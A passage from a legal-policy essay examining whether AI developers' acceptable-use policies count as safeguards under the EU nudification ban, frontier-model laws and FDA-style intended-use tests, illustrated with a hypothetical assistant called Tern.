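Suppose an inspector uploads photographs of 50 colleagues who have agreed to the test but not to the creation of nude images of themselves, and the system generates such images of 40 of them. This shows that the output is reproducible. The provider's only remaining defence would probably be that its safeguards were adequate, which is hard to argue after 40 failures.

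Capability alone does not breach the prohibition. According to the regulation's preamble, the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Foreseeable misuse alone does not breach it either, because a provider with adequate safeguards complies even if it expects people to attempt the abuse. The prohibition still gives foreseeable misuse a much more direct role than the rules for classifying high-risk systems do.

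The ban would not have covered everything that caused the outcry over Grok. It excludes partially nude pictures of adults that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, such as ordinary bikini pictures. Lawmakers kept the ban narrow partly to justify its interference with freedom of expression.

### Does a contractual ban count as a safeguard?

The preamble lists measures a provider could take, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, abuse detection and "usage restrictions". A provider could reasonably argue that the last of these includes its acceptable-use policy.

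Even so, a clause in the terms is very unlikely to be enough. The regulation requires "technical safety measures and other safeguards" that together reliably prevent the output. According to the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also consider how users could foreseeably get around them. A written ban cannot meet that standard if the model still produces the picture. It can help the provider meet its duty to correct misuse, because it gives the provider grounds to close an abuser's account.

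The Commission has taken a similar view of age limits under the Digital Services Act. Osborne Clarke's *Data protection and privacy regulation* explains that a platform cannot rely on terms that exclude minors and must take effective technical and organisational measures to keep them out.

What is reasonable also depends on how much control the provider keeps. A company that runs its model on its own website could be expected to trace and report misuse, but one that has released its model for download can do less after someone defeats the safeguards. The preamble makes open-source release a factor in deciding what corrections to expect.

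The regulation doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. The phrase "reliably prevent" in the binding text sounds stricter than "sufficiently reduce" in the preamble. If a filter blocked 99.9% of 3 million attempts, users would still obtain 3,000 images. A provider could call that filter reliable, but the people in those images would probably disagree. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

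Under the preamble, providers of systems meant for sexual images of consenting people should have a different kind of safeguard, a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A checkbox where the user promises that everyone has agreed would hardly be enough, because the user is the person most likely to lie.

### Duties that follow from a model's capabilities

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose exceptional capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Even if no product has failed, the provider must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

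These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety, and its preamble lists misuse among the influences on that risk. The accompanying code of practice covers models' help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. A developer therefore cannot escape the duties by banning weapons work in its terms, so they fill part of the gap left by the high-risk category.

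California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules, and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

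The California law also requires a developer to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer must therefore disclose its acceptable-use policy, but cannot use that policy to avoid the law. The law's main weakness is that each large developer writes its own framework. California can penalise a developer for breaking its promises or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law does not set a minimum standard for safeguards.

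New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 dealt with misuse more explicitly. It attributed harm by another person to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Developers would have had a partial defence when a user caused the harm, but it would have depended on whether they could reasonably have prevented it, not on what their terms prohibited.

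### Certainty and proof

Training-computation thresholds are more predictable than tests based on intended use or adequate safeguards, because a developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins. But computation is only a rough measure of danger. As training methods improve, a later model may acquire the same dangerous skill with less computation and stay below the threshold. The Commission can designate some models below the EU's threshold as having systemic risk, which reduces this problem but makes the rule somewhat less predictable.

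"Adequate" is not obviously clearer than "intended". A developer can review its own advertisements before publishing them, but it may not discover that its filters are inadequate until users find a way around them. The reference to state-of-the-art measures also means that an adequate filter may become inadequate within a year as better ones are developed.

Safeguards are usually easier to investigate than purpose, though. Prosecutors learned of Warner-Lambert's plans for Neurontin after a former employee came forward, but an authority can test an image generator from outside. It has to test quickly, because a provider can change a hosted model overnight. X tightened Grok's restrictions within weeks, so anyone investigating the original version would need company logs or the images users had posted.

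### The cost to harmless uses

Safeguards can affect everyone who uses a product, while inferring purpose leaves most harmless uses alone. An image filter that blocks every naked body would block a medical illustrator as well as an abuser. The EU ban reduces this problem by defining the forbidden output precisely. It does not cover non-realistic art or nude pictures of unidentifiable people, and it permits medical uses with consent and, in emergencies, sometimes without it.

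Drawing a similar line for computer security would be much harder. A nude image of a real person is harmful when she has not consented, and it is usually reasonable to refuse to make one unless someone proves that she has. But programmers constantly ask models to find flaws in code, mostly to repair them. If the law required safeguards that prevented every attack, developers might have to refuse much legitimate work. The EU's systemic-risk duties avoid this by requiring providers to assess and reduce the danger, without prohibiting any particular kind of answer.

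### Open weights and evasion

Users can retrain downloadable models, so the EU ban counts only outputs that they can obtain without significant technical modification. Nobody has yet settled how much modification is significant. An expert may need days to retrain a model, but once she publishes the result as a small add-on file, others may need only a few minutes to install it.

The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems does not apply to prohibited practices. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish campaign group, concludes that the ban may cover someone who adapts a general model and supplies a finished system for making the forbidden images. Alexandersson thinks it is less clear whether the ban covers distributing the weights alone. The developer of the original model could argue that it released a component, not a system, and that someone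 else removed the safeguards.

A provider can evade a badly enforced purpose test by changing how it describes its product, but a new description won't make an inadequate filter work. Both approaches fail if the authorities cannot reach the provider. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 22 members, the connection was a "gateway" page with a link to an undressing app beside their biography or portrait. Only eight members were shown in manipulated images.

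Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. They want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and they want payment companies, hosts and app stores to check whom they serve. A gateway page may not run an AI system, so a rule about the system's safeguards would not cover it, even though the link makes the page's purpose obvious.

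On 3 December, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). One day is too short to judge a ban, but The Brussels Times reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, which should matter to xAI but perhaps not to an anonymous operator abroad. The Commission has therefore also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

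### Where purpose still matters

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, describes a range of tools from apps openly advertised as able to sexualise real people to general-purpose AI. It would be strange to ask whether the advertised apps have adequate safeguards, because they are working as their sellers intend. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that gives new users their first few pictures free in return for an email address. An authority can act against such a service based on its sales page, without measuring how often it succeeds. The EU kept intended purpose as a separate ground for the ban for this reason.

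Purpose also helps to separate crime from poor engineering. In June 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on criminal-law rules that address AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, according to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026). Prison is easier to justify for someone who built a tool for that purpose than for an engineer whose filter failed. Similarly, the EU ban applies to users only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so someone who gets such an image by accident does not break it.

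Capability thresholds would miss WormGPT, because its seller reportedly built it on an old model trained with far less computing power than the minimum set by any of the frontier laws. The best evidence that he was selling a tool for crime was his advertisement to criminals.

Other uses are lawful but need supervision, so the aim is not to prevent them. A list of ten ranked names might be the result of a chess tournament or a decision about who gets a job interview. The EU wants the hiring system, but not the chess program, to be tested for bias and supervised by people. Only the purpose of the ranking distinguishes the two. A safeguard can support a provider's claim that its system is not for hiring, much as refusals can support a claim that a chatbot is not for voting advice, but regulators cannot tell from a safeguard which systems need the extra duties.

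In computer security, a safeguard may depend on the user's purpose, because a hired tester and an intruder can type the same request. Developers that place fewer restrictions on vetted customers are trying to find out what each customer wants the model for. An authority that examines the vetting will have to ask whether the developer wanted to know the customer's purpose.

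## What test could a regulator apply to a frontier model?

No legislature or court has adopted a general test for deciding when a developer's conduct overrides its acceptable-use policy. The test proposed here combines the drug, liability and EU rules in a new way, and its ranking of the evidence is a judgement, not existing law. Under this test, a regulator would disregard a written restriction if a reasonable person who had seen all the evidence would conclude that the developer wanted customers for the forbidden use. That conclusion matters only where a law attaches duties to the use. The regulator should need stronger evidence for a criminal charge than for a duty to keep records.

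Suppose a developer sells a general assistant called Tern. Its terms forbid using it to rank job applicants or break into computer systems. The launch page shows a manager uploading 200 CVs and Tern scoring each one out of ten. Sales staff tell prospective customers that Tern solved 43 of 50 problems in a hacking test.

### The evidence in order of weight

Direct encouragement comes first because it requires the least inference. If a Tern salesperson writes to a recruiter, "Let it rank your applicants for you," the ban in the terms hardly matters. The developer could still argue that one employee ignored his instructions, especially if it corrected him before anyone complained.

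Examples and templates rank slightly below an outright invitation because an example can be ambiguous. A picture of Tern reading one CV, for instance, might be meant for a job seeker who wants to improve it. The CV demonstration shows people how to rank applicants, though it doesn't tell them to, and it is difficult to think of another reason to publish it.

The third sign is a feature that has little use other than the one disclaimed. In the preamble to its intended-use rule (Federal Register, 2021), the FDA gives the example of a device sold as a therapeutic massager that works by ultrasonic waves. Such waves don't physically massage tissue, so the stated purpose doesn't explain the design. If Tern had a function that sent a rejection letter to every applicant who scored below six, the ban on ranking applicants would be just as hard to reconcile with the product. Developers seldom build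 such a function by accident, but a regulator has to rule out other uses before drawing a conclusion from it.

Sales incentives and internal plans rank fourth, although they can be the most revealing evidence. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) lists a manufacturer's "directions to its sales force" and its unpublished claims among the evidence the FDA may consider. In a case about a device called the Toftness Radiation Detector, a court relied partly on the seller's training programme and financial arrangements. But companies abandon many plans, and a commission on every sale is weak evidence that they intended any particular use. A plan that Tern's board approved and its staff carried out would deserve to rank much higher.

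Safeguards are fifth because effective refusals, like those of the chatbot that declines to give voting advice, support a written ban more strongly than missing refusals undermine it. A developer whose model lacks them may have been careless, or unable to build a filter that didn't also block legitimate users.

The sixth factor is how the developer responds to known misuse. This depends on what the developer happened to discover, so giving it more weight would discourage monitoring. But if the developer learns that a customer is breaking into other people's systems and still renews his subscription, its conduct begins to resemble encouragement. Lawmakers can also decide that knowledge of misuse is enough for liability when a product is especially dangerous. The FDA's preamble mentions a US law that penalises anyone who knowingly distributes human growth hormone for most unauthorised uses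 in people. A legislature could write a similar rule for access to models that can help design pathogens.

Bare capability is the weakest evidence of which uses a developer wants. Nearly every frontier model can score a CV, so that ability doesn't show whether a developer wants recruiters as customers. A regulator should give capability far more weight when deciding how strong a model's safeguards need to be.

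Developers could object that they can't predict how a regulator would weigh seven kinds of evidence. Commenters on the FDA's rule similarly argued that the Constitution requires clear boundaries, particularly where speech is involved. The FDA replied that the law doesn't require "meticulous specificity" and that manufacturers had shown little difficulty understanding its approach over nearly seven decades. AI developers have no comparable history of warning letters and guidance to learn from, so a regulator that adopted this test should publish worked examples before penalising anyone.

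### Four legal approaches to one assistant

The table applies four approaches to Tern. The FDA's rule and the *Hikma* standard apply only by analogy, since one governs medical products and the other patents. The safeguards test uses the criterion from the EU's ban on sexual deepfake systems, which is whether ordinary users can reliably obtain the forbidden result.

| Approach | Ranking job applicants | Breaking into computer systems |
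|---|---|---|
| FDA rule | Intended use, because the launch page contradicts the terms | Unclear, because the scores also appeal to defenders |
| *Hikma* standard | Clear encouragement, but no inducement unless the customer's ranking is unlawful | No inducement, because the scores are too vague |
| EU draft, paragraph 12 | High-risk, because the provider promotes the use it excludes | Outside the high-risk list |
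| Safeguards test | Fails if Tern scores CVs on request | Unknown until someone tests it |

The approaches give different results for the CVs because the FDA's rule and paragraph 12 classify the developer's own product, while *Hikma* concerns somebody else's wrong. Employers may often rank applicants lawfully, so there may be no wrong to induce. The same launch page could therefore subject Tern to the EU's strictest duties short of a ban without making its developer liable for inducement anywhere in the United States.

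The results for hacking are more troubling, because breaking into a hospital's network could do far more damage than a badly ranked shortlist, yet none of the three approaches that depend on purpose or encouragement clearly covers it. Only the safeguards test directly examines whether an intruder could use Tern. A regulator responsible for both uses would therefore do better to start with how the developer promoted Tern when assessing hiring, and with how Tern behaves when assessing hacking.

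### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the developer replaces the CV demonstration with one in which Tern checks a job advertisement for discriminatory wording. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists such a checker as an example of a tool that is not high-risk, and a tool that scores or shortlists candidates as an example of one that is. If all of Tern's other materials repeat the exclusion, the exclusion should now hold under paragraph 12, and probably under the FDA's approach too. It would still fail the safeguards test, because Tern still scores any CV that a user uploads.

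Suppose the demonstration stays but the developer trains Tern to refuse to score applicants. Tern then passes the safeguards test, but it remains high-risk on a literal reading of paragraph 12 because the provider is still promoting the use. That would be a strange result if the page were merely out of date, and the sensible remedy would be to correct the page. A recruiter who had bought Tern because of the demonstration could also reasonably complain of false advertising.

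Changing the sales pitch would affect the hacking claim more. If staff showed customers a slide that read "Gets into any network, no permission needed", the message would be affirmative and clear enough to meet the standard in *Hikma*, and no ban in the terms would protect the developer. Proving inducement would still require showing that a customer acted on the message.

If the same slide never left the company, the approaches would again give different results. The FDA counts internal claims. A private plaintiff would probably need some outward act as well, and might never see the slide. The slide would be awkward evidence under paragraph 12, because the Act's definition of intended purpose refers only to information that the provider supplies. An EU authority that found a secret plan to sell Tern to recruiters might therefore have to look for evidence of it in what customers received.

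### Published danger evaluations

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and often publish the results in safety reports. Suppose Tern's score of 43 out of 50 comes from such a report. The report would then prove that the developer knew Tern could help intruders. A regulator may fairly consider that knowledge when asking whether the safeguards were strong enough, but it should not treat the report as evidence that the developer wants intruders as customers.

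If a regulator treated a developer's safety tests as proof of bad intent, the developer would have a reason to keep quiet, as with the safety warnings that the FDA disregards. The regulator would also be punishing compliance, because the EU requires providers of the most capable models to test them for systemic risks. In *Hikma*, according to Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the Supreme Court likewise refused to turn "adherence to the law and industry standards into building blocks for illegal conduct".

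The protection shouldn't extend to everything a developer calls research. Some companies asked the FDA to exclude all scientific exchange when it determines intended use. The agency declined, partly because companies might then promote new uses based on incomplete or flawed data. A developer could likewise put a sales pitch in a safety report, or attach a guide to getting the best attacks out of Tern. The protection should cover the measurements and warnings, but not the guide.

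The sales team's use of the score falls somewhere in between. In the report, the figure appears beside an account of the safeguards and the test's limits, but the sales team uses it as a reason to buy. That makes it part of Tern's positioning, so a regulator can count it, though on its own it is weak evidence of which buyers the developer wants. Developers that don't test at all should gain nothing from this rule, because without results they would find it harder to prove that their safeguards were adequate.

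### Security researchers, resellers and altered models

Much depends on who hears the sales pitch. If the sales team quotes the score to a bank's head of security and the contract limits Tern to systems the bank owns, the score is consistent with the written ban on break-ins. If the team quotes it to anonymous buyers who tick a box marked "researcher", the developer can claim little credit for choosing a professional audience. The FDA's rule on off-label prescribing refers to health care providers, whom it describes as people licensed or otherwise authorised by a state. Security testing in the United States has no general equivalent of a medical licence, so the developer has to check the buyer's identity and permission itself. A regulator could then ask how many applicants the developer had turned down.

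People outside the company may also promote the forbidden use. Under the FDA's device rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), intended use depends on the intent of those legally responsible for the labelling "or their representatives". An influencer whom Tern's developer pays to film himself ranking applicants could well be a representative. An unpaid enthusiast who makes the same video is not, and the developer shouldn't have to search the internet for such videos. But if the developer reposts one on its own site, that video becomes one of the developer's examples.

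A reseller can acquire duties of its own. Suppose a recruitment company builds a service on Tern and advertises it for shortlisting applicants, although Tern's developer has consistently excluded that use. DLA Piper reads the EU draft as placing the burden of a specific high-risk use largely on whoever determines and directs that use, here the recruitment company. The developer's position would be much worse if it had supplied the reseller's demonstration or charged the reseller for each applicant ranked. If a reseller only puts its own name on a system that is already high-risk, the European Commission notes that the two companies may allocate the duties differently by contract.

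The same issue is harder to settle with open weights. Suppose the developer lets people download Tern, and a stranger retrains it to stop refusing to help with attacks and sells it as a break-in tool. His advertisement is evidence of his own intent, but not of the original developer's, unless that developer published instructions for removing the refusals or featured the altered version on its own pages. The developer can't recall the copies, so a regulator should judge its response by what it still controls, such as its own pages and the safeguards in its next release.

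The regulator might also have to reach different conclusions about the downloadable and hosted versions of the same model. Tern's refusals do little to limit the downloadable version if a competent programmer can remove them in an afternoon, but they could still be a real limit on the hosted version.

### Where the drug analogy breaks

An approved drug has a label that the FDA has reviewed against evidence, so "off-label" has a definite meaning. Most AI models have nothing similar. Tern's developer wrote the lists of permitted and forbidden uses and can rewrite them whenever it likes, so its ban deserves less deference than an approved label. Nor is a use suspicious just because the terms don't mention it. A drug company that promotes an off-label use avoids a review the law requires, but a developer that promotes a new use for its model often has no required review to avoid.

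The second difference is that no prescriber stands between Tern and its user, so the FDA's reason for tolerating a seller's knowledge doesn't apply. When an intruder asks Tern for help, nobody is there to overrule him. An employer does stand between Tern and the job applicant, but the employer wants a shortlist faster and isn't acting on the applicant's behalf.

The third difference is that a hosted developer can often see what its customers are doing. A drug company doesn't know who took which tablet, but Tern's developer can detect a customer attacking a hospital and cut him off the same day. This is a good reason to give the response to misuse more weight than drug law does, at least once the developer has identified a particular customer. A drawback of monitoring is that the developer may have to read confidential documents. The developer of a downloadable model can see little more of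 how customers use it than a drug company can.

### Scholars on borrowing from the FDA

Most of the scholarship concerns medical AI, where the FDA already has authority. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, argues that the agency's device rules are a poor model even there. He compares its decision to treat software as a device to "classifying methods for peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances". More importantly, he objects that an engineer can work out a catheter's safe uses from its width and flow rate, but nobody can work out a trained model's safe uses by inspecting its design. Yet 96 per cent of AI-enabled devices reached the market through a route that relies on similarity to an earlier device and usually requires no clinical trial.

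Kim also describes a small version of the frontier developer's problem. The FDA authorised Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke only to alert doctors to scans that might show a stroke, so that doctors look at those scans first. He reasons that the underlying model must have learned something close to diagnosis to do this. Doctors who find the alerts reliable may start to use them as a diagnosis, although nobody has tested them for that purpose.

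Kim's preferred remedies are to review medical AI as the FDA reviews drugs or to create a new centre within the agency. Drug-style trials suit a product with a defined use and a measurable result, and nobody could run one for everything Tern does. But a regulator could test a few dangerous uses, for instance by comparing how far novices get into a simulated network with and without Tern's help. Kim cites a review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems performed worse on outside data than on the data their developers had used, about half of them by only a small margin. The finding is about diagnosis, but it is a reason to be wary of a developer's own figures for how often its filters work.

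Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that the FDA had not addressed off-label use of AI devices at all. She wants more FDA regulation, through formal rules rather than non-binding guidance, along with state regulation and cooperation with the FTC. Her main concern is that doctors are not specialists in AI and may be unable to make a fully informed decision about off-label use. If she is right, the usual reason for trusting the prescriber is weaker for AI even in medicine, and an ordinary chatbot user has still less protection. The FTC's involvement would make sense for frontier models too, because a launch page that contradicts the developer's terms may also mislead customers.

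A third proposal is for national governments to keep registers of frontier models, as the FDA does for drugs, devices and the companies that make them, but without the FDA's power of approval. Under the plan in *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), a developer would have to report what a model does, the results of any evaluations and its plans for monitoring use before releasing the model, and then confirm or update the entry twice a year. The authors reject licensing and mandatory standards, mainly to keep the burden on developers low.

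Such a register would help a regulator apply this test. An inspector could compare a dated description of Tern's functions with the launch page from the same week, and developers could report dangerous abilities confidentially without advertising them. But the developer would write the entry, and would have the same reasons to understate its plans there as in its terms. McKernon and colleagues propose fining companies a share of their turnover for failing to comply, though a developer could comply by filing a complete and accurate entry about a poorly protected model.

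Together, these proposals support borrowing the FDA's way of weighing evidence more than borrowing its approval system. Regulators in any industry can compare a company's words with its conduct, but approval requires someone to define a product's uses in advance, which is hardest for a general-purpose model.

### When an acceptable-use policy is a real limit

The ban on ranking applicants would count as a real limit only if Tern's developer first made it specific. Customers and inspectors would know what to look for if the rule were "Do not score, rank or reject job applicants, even if a person reviews the result", but not if it were "use responsibly in employment". The developer would then have to remove the CV demonstration and state the same ban in its templates, sales guides and contracts with resellers. Any exception should be in writing and name the customer and the permitted use.

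The product would also have to follow the rule. Tern should decline to rank applicants even when a user calls them "candidates for a prize". The developer should repeat its tests after each update, because a filter that worked before a change may not work afterward. Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly replaced and retrained only the final layer of one language model, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points. Outside testers should also have permission to check the product.

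The ban on break-ins needs different treatment, since Tern can't refuse all security work without becoming useless to defenders. The developer would have to ask for proof of permission before helping with an attack on a live system, and check a sample of that proof. It should pay no commission on customers who fail the check. When it finds an intruder, it should close the account promptly and record how long that took.

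The test doesn't require perfect enforcement. Some users will get past any filter, and a few doing so wouldn't show that the developer wanted them to. A regulator would learn more from the business the developer had turned down, such as an order from a recruitment agency that wanted to use Tern for shortlisting.
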